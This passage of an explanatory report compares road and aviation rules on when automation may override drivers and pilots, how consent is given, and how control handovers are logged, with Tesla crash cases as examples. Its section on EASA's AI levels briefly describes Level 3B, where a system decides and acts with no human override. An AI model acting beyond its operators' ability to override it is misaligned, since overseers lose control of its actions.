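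"Passively" means that the driver doesn't have to do anything, such as blow into a tube, so the system can test the driver and act on the result without the driver's agreement. The European Union requires much less. New cars there must make it easier to install an alcohol interlock, which stops the engine from starting until the driver passes a breath test, but they don't have to come with one.

Opponents call the US technology a government "kill switch". Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky, proposed denying it funds, but the House of Representatives rejected the idea by 229 votes to 201 in November 2023 and again, by a wider margin, in January 2026. The Act does not provide for police or officials to shut down a car remotely, so the phrase is misleading if it suggests that someone outside the car would operate the switch.

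The critics have a stronger case when they object to the car making the decision. The Act doesn't give a sober driver any way to contest a wrong result, even if the driver is fleeing a fire or taking someone to hospital. It also doesn't specify what a car should do if it detects impairment at motorway speed, when shutting off the engine could be more dangerous than letting the driver continue to the next exit.

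An example with invented numbers shows why the technology would need to be very accurate. Suppose one trip in 500 has a drunk driver, the system catches 90% of them, and it wrongly flags one sober driver in 1,000. In 100,000 trips, it would stop 180 drunk drivers and about 100 sober ones. That trade-off may be worthwhile, given that drunk driving kills more than 10,000 people a year in the United States. But if every car had the system and Americans made 500 million car trips a day, it would stop about half a million sober drivers daily.

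The Act set a deadline of November 2024 for the standard. By then the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had issued only an early request for comments, in January 2024, and it appears not to have issued a final rule by December 2026. The agency must give carmakers at least two years to comply after it issues a rule, so no new car has to include the technology yet.

### The pilot's final authority

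Aviation law states human authority more strongly than road law does. US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and give that pilot the final say over it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may depart from the flight rules as far as necessary. International rules also give the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft.

These provisions mainly settle disputes between people, such as a pilot and an air traffic controller. They don't give the pilot power over every piece of software, and regulators have approved Airbus aircraft whose computers block some pilot commands. The law therefore only partly supports Billings's argument that responsibility requires authority.

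The law sometimes requires pilots to follow a machine's instructions. Under European rules, a pilot must respond immediately when the collision-avoidance system TCAS instructs them to climb, even if an air traffic controller has told them to descend. The pilot may disregard the TCAS instruction only if following it would endanger the aircraft. TCAS therefore has more authority over the decision than most systems that only give warnings.

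Certification rules deal more directly with conflicts over the controls. The US and European standards for large aircraft require each pilot to have a quick way to disconnect the autopilot and automatic thrust. The autopilot also "may not create a potential hazard" when a pilot applies force to override it. FAA guidance adds that significant force on the controls should normally disconnect the autopilot. These requirements address the kind of conflict between pilot and autopilot that led to the Nagoya crash.

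The autopilot rule didn't cover MCAS, which acted when the pilots were flying by hand. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed a law in 2020 requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that changes the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew. This requirement would have exposed MCAS to more scrutiny, but the law doesn't prohibit such systems or require pilots to agree to them.

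### European levels for AI in the cockpit

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how they share work and authority with people. Its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) sets out three levels, each with two parts.

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to what the person can perceive or analyse |
| 1B | Helps the person decide and choose an action |
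| 2A | Cooperates, carrying out tasks under an agreed division of work |
| 2B | Collaborates, adjusting goals and tasks with the person as they go |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but the person can override it |
| 3B | Decides and acts without the possibility of an override |

The step from 3A to 3B is useful because it separates whether a human can override the machine from how much the machine does. EASA suggests that a system without an override might support safety when, for example, human oversight is lost. The classification doesn't mean that such a system would get approval, and the agency's detailed 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only Levels 1 and 2.

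The levels are less precise about consent than Regulation 171's classes. A Level 2 system might carry out a task after the pilot approves it or under a division of work that they agreed earlier. A pilot who has fallen asleep can't approve a task, but the system could still act under the earlier agreement. Regulation 171's classes are narrower, but they specify who must do what before a particular manoeuvre begins.

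EASA has also examined proposals to fly airliners with fewer pilots at the controls, including one in which one pilot would fly during cruise while the other rested. A 2025 study for the agency concluded that, with current cockpits, this could not be shown to be as safe as having two pilots on duty. The concerns included incapacitation, fatigue, the loss of cross-checking, and the grogginess of a pilot called back from sleep. Flying an airliner with only one pilot on board would be even harder to justify, because no second pilot could return to the cockpit.

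### When the operator is incapacitated

Road rules increasingly rely on the car to notice an unfit driver, while airline rules rely mainly on another person.

| Situation | Who or what notices | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted driving, Regulation 171 | The car, from hands and eyes | Warnings, then a safe stop |
| Automated lane-keeping, Regulation 157 | The car, from signs that the driver is available | A transition demand, then a controlled stop |
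| Manual driving with a UN-approved drowsiness system | The car | A warning only |
| Airliner with two pilots | The other pilot | That pilot takes control and lands |
| Light aircraft with one pilot | Possibly nobody | No automatic response required |

GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* reports that the forum adopted the new warning-only rule by 35 votes to none. The rule leaves a drowsy driver in control, whereas the US mandate would let the car stop an impaired driver. This is partly because the systems are meant to detect different conditions, and a warning that may wake a drowsy driver won't reduce a drunk driver's impairment.

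Airlines train pilots to suspect incapacitation when a colleague doesn't respond properly to repeated calls. The healthy pilot then takes over without waiting for permission. The repeated calls resemble the escalating warnings in a car, but a pilot can also ask a question, look at the colleague's face and judge whether an odd answer makes sense.

Aviation doctors use a rough calculation, known as the one per cent rule, to decide how much medical risk is acceptable with two pilots. A pilot with a 1% chance of incapacitation in a year has about a one-in-a-million chance in any hour. About a tenth of flight time is so critical that a sudden collapse might cause a crash, and the rule assumes that the other pilot fails to recover in one such case in 100:

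$$10^{-6}\times 0.1\times 0.01 = 10^{-9}$$

The formula gives one crash in a billion hours, the usual target for catastrophic failures. With only one pilot, incapacitation in any phase of flight would lead to a crash unless a machine took over. To meet the same target, the machine would have to fail in no more than one in 1,000 such emergencies. It would also have to avoid taking over from healthy pilots, a risk the formula leaves out.

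Rules for smaller aircraft require less protection against a pilot collapsing. Private pilots routinely fly alone, and US rules let operators of some small commercial aircraft use an approved autopilot instead of a co-pilot when flying on instruments. An ordinary autopilot can keep the aircraft level after the pilot collapses, but it can't land. European rules require more frequent medical examinations for pilots over 40 who carry paying passengers alone. Regulators have approved Autoland for some of these aircraft, but they don't require it.

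Road and aviation rules differ partly for practical reasons. A car can stop within seconds, and a needless stop on the hard shoulder usually does little harm. An aircraft has to find a runway, descend and land, so a machine that wrongly classifies the pilot as unfit takes control for much longer. This is a good reason for aviation rules to require stronger evidence before a machine takes over, but that requirement doesn't help a lone pilot who has already lost consciousness.

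## How consent is given and recorded

Much of the permission these rules depend on comes long before an emergency, when an owner taps a touchscreen or a pilot completes a training course. If the machine later takes control and something goes wrong, investigators have to establish what the person agreed to and whether the person or the machine was in control at each moment.

### A tap on the screen

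Tesla's Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, shows how owners typically give advance consent. The first time an owner turns the feature on in the settings menu, the screen displays a warning, and the owner must agree to keep their hands on the wheel and remain responsible for the car. The setting then stays on. On later trips, the driver engages Autosteer with a stalk or button and sees only a brief reminder. Someone who borrows the car may never see the original warning.

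Tesla's cabin camera checks whether the driver is watching the road, and its images stay in the car unless the owner separately agrees to share them. But in 2021, drivers who wanted to test an early version of the company's Full Self-Driving software had to let Tesla collect images from inside and outside the car, linked to that vehicle, after a crash or a serious safety risk.

Regulation 171 requires the driver to switch the assistance on again for every trip, but the driver isn't given the explanation of the system again each time. Manufacturers must publish that explanation in free, non-technical material that covers what the system can't do, how to override it, how it monitors the driver and how to manage privacy. The material must not mislead customers about the level of automation. UNECE acknowledges in the regulation's introduction that neither the rules nor the approval authority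 can guarantee that drivers review and understand the material. The FIA similarly says that the owner of a car that can drive itself may not know how to use it safely.

Manufacturers can also add features by software update to cars that people already own. Under the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a manufacturer that adds automated lane-keeping this way in the UK must explain how it will ensure that the owner or keeper consents, and how it will tell them to update the car's registration and inform their insurer. An owner who has to contact an insurer is likely to notice that the car's legal position has changed.

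Instead of just seeing a warning screen, an airline pilot trains on the particular type of aircraft and takes a test with an examiner, and the airline keeps the records. This is good evidence that the pilot understood what the course covered, but not that the pilot understood anything it left out, such as MCAS. Private flying has looser requirements. A pilot must follow the limits in a flight-manual supplement even without having read them, and the supplement for Autoland is incomplete.

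### Comparison with consent in medicine

US rules on research with human subjects follow the Belmont Report (1979), which divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Participants may withdraw at any time without penalty. Doctors follow a similar standard when treating patients, although the law varies between countries.

The touchscreen and the manual inform drivers reasonably well before they consent, but advertising can undermine that information. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a court opinion that mentioned a 2016 Tesla commercial stating that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". Someone who remembers that line may well take the warning screen for a formality. A surgeon would undermine consent in the same way by telling a patient that the risks on the form were only there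 for the lawyers.

Comprehension is the weakest part of the consent process. A doctor can ask patients to explain the procedure in their own words, but a touchscreen warning doesn't test whether the driver understood it. Drivers in Muslim and Itoh's study who received a short manual understood their system poorly. Asking owners a few questions about the system's limits before first use would be a simple improvement, though some would guess until they passed. Updates make the problem worse, because an owner who accepted a warning three years ago may now be driving with very different software. US researchers, by contrast, must tell participants about significant new findings that might change their minds about taking part.

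How voluntary consent is depends on what a person loses by refusing. Someone who declines Autosteer can still drive the car, so that choice is fairly voluntary. It is less voluntary if an employer chose the car, and the US mandate on impaired drivers would leave no choice.

Drivers can usually withdraw consent more easily than patients can, by braking or pressing a button, but they can't do so while hard protection is active. A patient under anaesthetic can't withdraw consent either, but the surgeon may continue because the patient knew this beforehand and agreed to it. An owner who doesn't know that the car may ignore the steering wheel has not given comparable consent.

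Medicine also has a rule for people who can't answer. Doctors may give an unconscious patient urgent treatment unless they know of an earlier refusal. They rely on what the patient would probably want, and don't treat silence as consent. They must have good grounds to believe that the patient can't decide, and may do only what can't wait. The same reasoning supports a car that stops for an unconscious driver. Stopping on the hard shoulder is urgent enough to meet the second condition, but driving the person another 50 kilometres home is not.

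### People who agree to nothing

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential road in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing Marta Avila, the 76-year-old who lived there. She had not bought the car or agreed to its risks. Informed consent lets people accept risks only to themselves, so an owner's agreement can't cover pedestrians, other drivers or people at home.

Passengers have only slightly more opportunity to consent. A robotaxi customer accepts terms of service in an app, but a person getting a lift from a friend may not know that the car has automation. Passengers in an aircraft with Autoland may not learn that it can land itself until the system's voice announcements begin.

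For all these people, permission has to come from public decisions about which systems to approve and who pays for the harm. Emergency medicine offers a partial model. US rules allow some trials on patients who are too ill to consent, but researchers must first consult the communities concerned, and they must make the plans and results public. Regulation 171 is less demanding, because manufacturers must report to the approval authority at least once a year, but the main text doesn't require them to publish the reports.

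The required figures also omit how often drivers overrode the system or turned down a manoeuvre it proposed, which would be the most useful data for studying consent. They include only distance driven, system-initiated deactivations and the number of times the car acted because the driver seemed unavailable.

### Crash recorders and control logs

Many cars carry an event data recorder to help reconstruct collisions. The UN rules for these recorders, published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, describe a temporary memory that the car continuously overwrites. In a crash, the recorder saves the last few seconds of data, including speed and pedal use. It must also record sensor failures, so that investigators don't mistake missing data for a driver doing nothing.

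Regulation 157 requires every car with automated lane-keeping to have a data storage system for automated driving, so that investigators can establish who was in control. The storage system logs the date and time whenever the lane-keeping system starts or stops, issues a transition demand, or begins an emergency or minimal risk manoeuvre. Many entries also include a reason. For a deactivation, the log shows whether the driver pressed the off switch or overrode the system by steering, braking or accelerating. It also shows when the car reduced or suppressed the driver's input, so it records hard protection as well as ordinary handovers. Investigators must be able to identify the software version in use at the time.

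The 2026 automated-driving regulation combines the two kinds of recording. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the guidance behind the regulation's data rules covers time-stamped events such as activation, deactivation, leaving the conditions the system was designed for, and fallback. Around a collision, the car would also store a continuous series of motion and sensor data, with images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after.

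| | Crash recorder | Regulation 157 log | 2026 regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Seconds around a crash | Changes of control over months | Both |
| Date and time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vehicle motion | Yes | No | Yes, around a crash |
| Images | No | No | Yes, around a crash |

For privacy reasons, the crash recorder does not store the date or time. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026), a proposed amendment puts the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about any user, and the date and time outside the regulation's scope. Investigators can still match the crash record to the Regulation 157 log, because that log has an entry for the moment the crash recorder triggers.

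The crash recorder is due to become more precise. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group drafting the rules chose ten readings a second over two for the next version, despite industry objections to the burden. A tug on the wheel lasting 0.3 seconds can fall between readings half a second apart, but would appear in about three readings at the higher rate. The group was also discussing which data from driver-assistance systems to add. Adding such data would help with Level 2 cars, because the main text of Regulation 171 doesn't require a control log.

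Regulation 171 requires the manufacturer to notify the authority of any crash it learns of that injured someone or set off the airbags, if the system was on within the previous five seconds. The rule therefore does not cover a crash ten seconds after a driver switches the system off, even though the driver may not yet be watching the road normally again.

Near misses are even harder to record. The working group hadn't settled what should count as one, and carmakers warned in a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs that sudden braking was too sensitive a trigger for heavy vehicles. If a lorry saves data every time it brakes hard, it may overwrite important data. Until regulators solve this, the logs will contain far more detail about handovers that ended in a crash than about those that nearly did.

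### Germany's recording duty

Germany legislated before the UN rules existed. Since 2017, its Road Traffic Act has required cars with highly or fully automated driving to store the time and satellite-navigation position whenever control passes between driver and system, the car prompts the driver to take over, or a technical fault occurs. UN Regulation 157 doesn't require the position. In *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022), the international carmakers' association OICA complained that some countries wanted extra data such as location, and that the regulation had no common rules on data availability, access and retrieval.

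A car's recorded position can matter to liability because it can show whether the car was on a motorway that the system was approved for or had already left it. But recording position also makes the safety log a partial record of where the owner has been.

A 2021 German law on driverless vehicles comes closer to recording consent itself. When such a vehicle can't continue, it may propose an alternative manoeuvre to a remote human supervisor, who can approve it. The vehicle's keeper must store the number and times of these approvals. The Regulation 157 log has no entry for proposals and the responses to them, mainly because a car that drives itself seldom needs to propose a manoeuvre.

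### Recorders in aircraft

An airliner's flight data recorder holds at least 25 hours of readings, including whether the autopilot was engaged, its mode, and the positions of the pilots' controls and the control surfaces. Investigators can therefore distinguish what the pilot commanded from what the aircraft did. The Australian investigators used these readings to establish that the Qantas captain's sidestick briefly had no effect.

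Cockpit voice recorders capture evidence that car logs lack. If one pilot says "I have control" and the other answers, investigators can hear the offer and the agreement. They can often hear confusion too, such as a pilot asking what the aircraft is doing. Older recorders keep two hours of audio or less, while newer rules require 25 hours.

Many small private aircraft don't have to carry either recorder, although their avionics may store some flight data. The public account of the King Air's automatic landing therefore relies largely on radio traffic and the operator's statement.

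### A disputed handover

Suppose a car with Regulation 157 lane-keeping hits a stationary van on a motorway at 108 km/h. The driver says the car steered into the van, but the manufacturer says the driver had taken over. The log below is invented but uses the regulation's types of entry.

| Time | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 18:02:11 | System activated | |
| 18:41:07 | Transition demand | Unplanned event |
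| 18:41:12 | System deactivated | Override by steering |
| 18:41:14 | Crash recorder triggered | |
| 18:41:14 | Collision detected | |

The entries show that the automated system was driving for 39 minutes, that it requested a takeover, and that a steering input ended the automation about five seconds later. There is no entry for suppressed steering, which the car would have recorded, so it did not suppress the driver's steering. The driver is wrong if they mean that the system was still active at impact.

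But the system may have steered badly until 18:41:12, and the driver may have pulled the wheel to correct it. The log contains no steering angles, so investigators would need the crash recorder to check this. If its readings go back five seconds from the crash, they cover the last three seconds of automated driving and the two seconds after it.

The two-second figure is uncertain. If the log drops fractions of a second from each recorded time, the real interval could be anything between one and three seconds, so the driver would have had control for 30 to 90 metres. Hardly anyone could have avoided the van in 30 metres, but an alert driver with 90 metres might at least have slowed down a good deal.

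The entry "override by steering" also doesn't mean that the driver understood the request. The same entry would appear if the driver saw the van and swerved, if the driver woke with a start and clutched the wheel, or if a passenger grabbed it. Regulation 157's check that the driver is attentive doesn't rule these cases out, because a hard enough pull on the wheel bypasses it. According to the copy of the regulation published by MarkLines, a car-industry information service, the car's own screens must stop showing films and other entertainment as soon as the car issues a transition demand. The built-in display had therefore probably gone blank, but the driver could still have been looking at a phone.

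The 2026 regulation would improve this evidence, because its images would start at about 18:41:07, when the car made its request. They would probably show when the van came into view. But if the driver had waited the full ten seconds that Regulation 157 normally allows and then crashed, the images would have started three seconds after the request. Images of the road also can't show where the driver was looking.

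A log designed to record consent would store the wording of the message, where the driver was looking and how long they took to answer. It would still leave doubt about whether the driver understood what they were agreeing to. Some pilots in Olson's study opened the page that showed the error and still missed it, so a record of their gaze would have made them look better informed than they were. The extra data would be most useful for ruling out consent, for example by showing that the driver never looked up.

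### Two crashes with a foot on the accelerator

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while its driver bent down to look for a dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend (Insurance Journal, 2026). The driver had a foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control but left Autosteer on.

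Tesla argued that the driver had overridden the system and was to blame. The victims' side argued that Tesla let Autopilot operate on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged drivers to overrate it. The car had recorded the pressure on the pedal but had no way to record what the driver expected it to do. The driver testified to trusting the technology too much and expecting the car to brake for an obstacle.

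In August 2025, a Miami jury assigned 67% of the responsibility for a fatal Autopilot crash to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Tesla was held liable for about $43 million of the $129 million in compensatory damages, plus $200 million in punitive damages. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, written by defence lawyers, calls it the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable in a wrongful death case tied directly to Autopilot's operation. The jurors evidently accepted that the driver had made the decisive input, but didn't think this made the driver solely responsible.

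The car had sent a record of the crash to Tesla's servers within minutes, but Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it couldn't find the record. Their expert then recovered it from the car's computer, and Tesla located its copy. Tesla denied hiding anything. Even if that is true, the victims depended for years on the company they were suing to tell them what evidence existed.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and several groups filed briefs supporting it that July. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also filed a brief. Its summary of that brief, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*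 (2026), objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt non-standard features. The summary listed the appeal as pending in August.

A driver can be mostly at fault for a crash while the manufacturer's conduct still deserves punishment, so the argument about punitive damages is weaker than it sounds. The size of the award is easier to attack because it is nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation. Florida's attorney general also filed in the appeal. Electrek reports that the arguments overlapped with a state bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems. The bill died in committee in March 2026.

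The crash in Katy raises the same problem. According to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026), the driver said the car was in self-driving mode. The National Transportation Safety Board confirmed that Full Self-Driving (Supervised) had been engaged, but found that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car hit the house at over 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. These findings suggest that the software wasn't to blame, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

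That conclusion is probably right about the speed, but a system can be engaged and overridden at the same time. Under Regulation 171, which doesn't apply in Texas but describes a similar arrangement, pressing the accelerator overrides only the speed control. The system may stay active, and it resumes control of the speed afterwards. A driver may therefore believe that the car is driving while they are controlling its speed with the accelerator.

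A pedal reading of 100% also doesn't show why someone pressed the pedal. Mistaking the accelerator for the brake, passing out with a foot on the pedal and speeding up on purpose would all produce the same reading. The driver faced a manslaughter charge and had not entered a plea by mid-July, when the board said that all aspects of the crash were still under investigation.

### Access, privacy and retention

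The UN working party agreed that data from the control log could be used for other purposes, including liability, but that this was not the primary goal, according to a session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs. An owner who accepts the log as a safety measure may be helping to create evidence against themselves, and by the standards of medical research, the consent screen should include that warning.

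How long the evidence lasts depends on the country and on how much the owner drives. A note to Regulation 157 equates 2,500 entries with roughly six months of use, or about 14 entries a day. Once the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest ones. A commuter whose car generates 40 entries a day would fill a memory of that size in about two months. Overwriting hardly matters after a serious crash, because the car probably stops being driven, but it could matter when someone disputes a minor collision or a speeding fine months later.

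German law requires the data to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. Traffic authorities may request it, and the keeper must arrange for it to be given to people who need it to pursue or defend a claim over the accident. In the UK, the Vehicle Certification Agency requires manufacturers to state the retention period and explain how to download the data.

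In the United States, a 2015 federal law makes crash recorder data the property of the car's owner or lessee. Others generally need consent or a court order to access it, with a few exceptions such as safety investigations. The law concerns the recorder in the car, so it does little to help an owner obtain data the car has already sent to the manufacturer, which was the difficulty in the Key Largo case.

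US law prohibits the safety board from releasing cockpit audio, aviation's most intrusive type of recording, to the public, although the board may publish relevant parts of a transcript. Courts also restrict how parties to a lawsuit can use the recording. These limits help explain why pilots tolerate a microphone at work. Car owners have had no comparable assurance about cabin cameras.

The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes several useful changes in the draft global version of the 2026 rules. The car would protect the data from tampering and unauthorised access, and make it retrievable through an electronic interface in standard formats. Manufacturers would have to supply the information needed to interpret it, so an independent expert wouldn't have to guess what a code meant. In May, the drafters had not yet settled what counts as "readily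 accessible" and planned to submit guidance on it in July. If the definition lets crash victims get the log without going through the manufacturer, it would prevent much of what went wrong after Key Largo.
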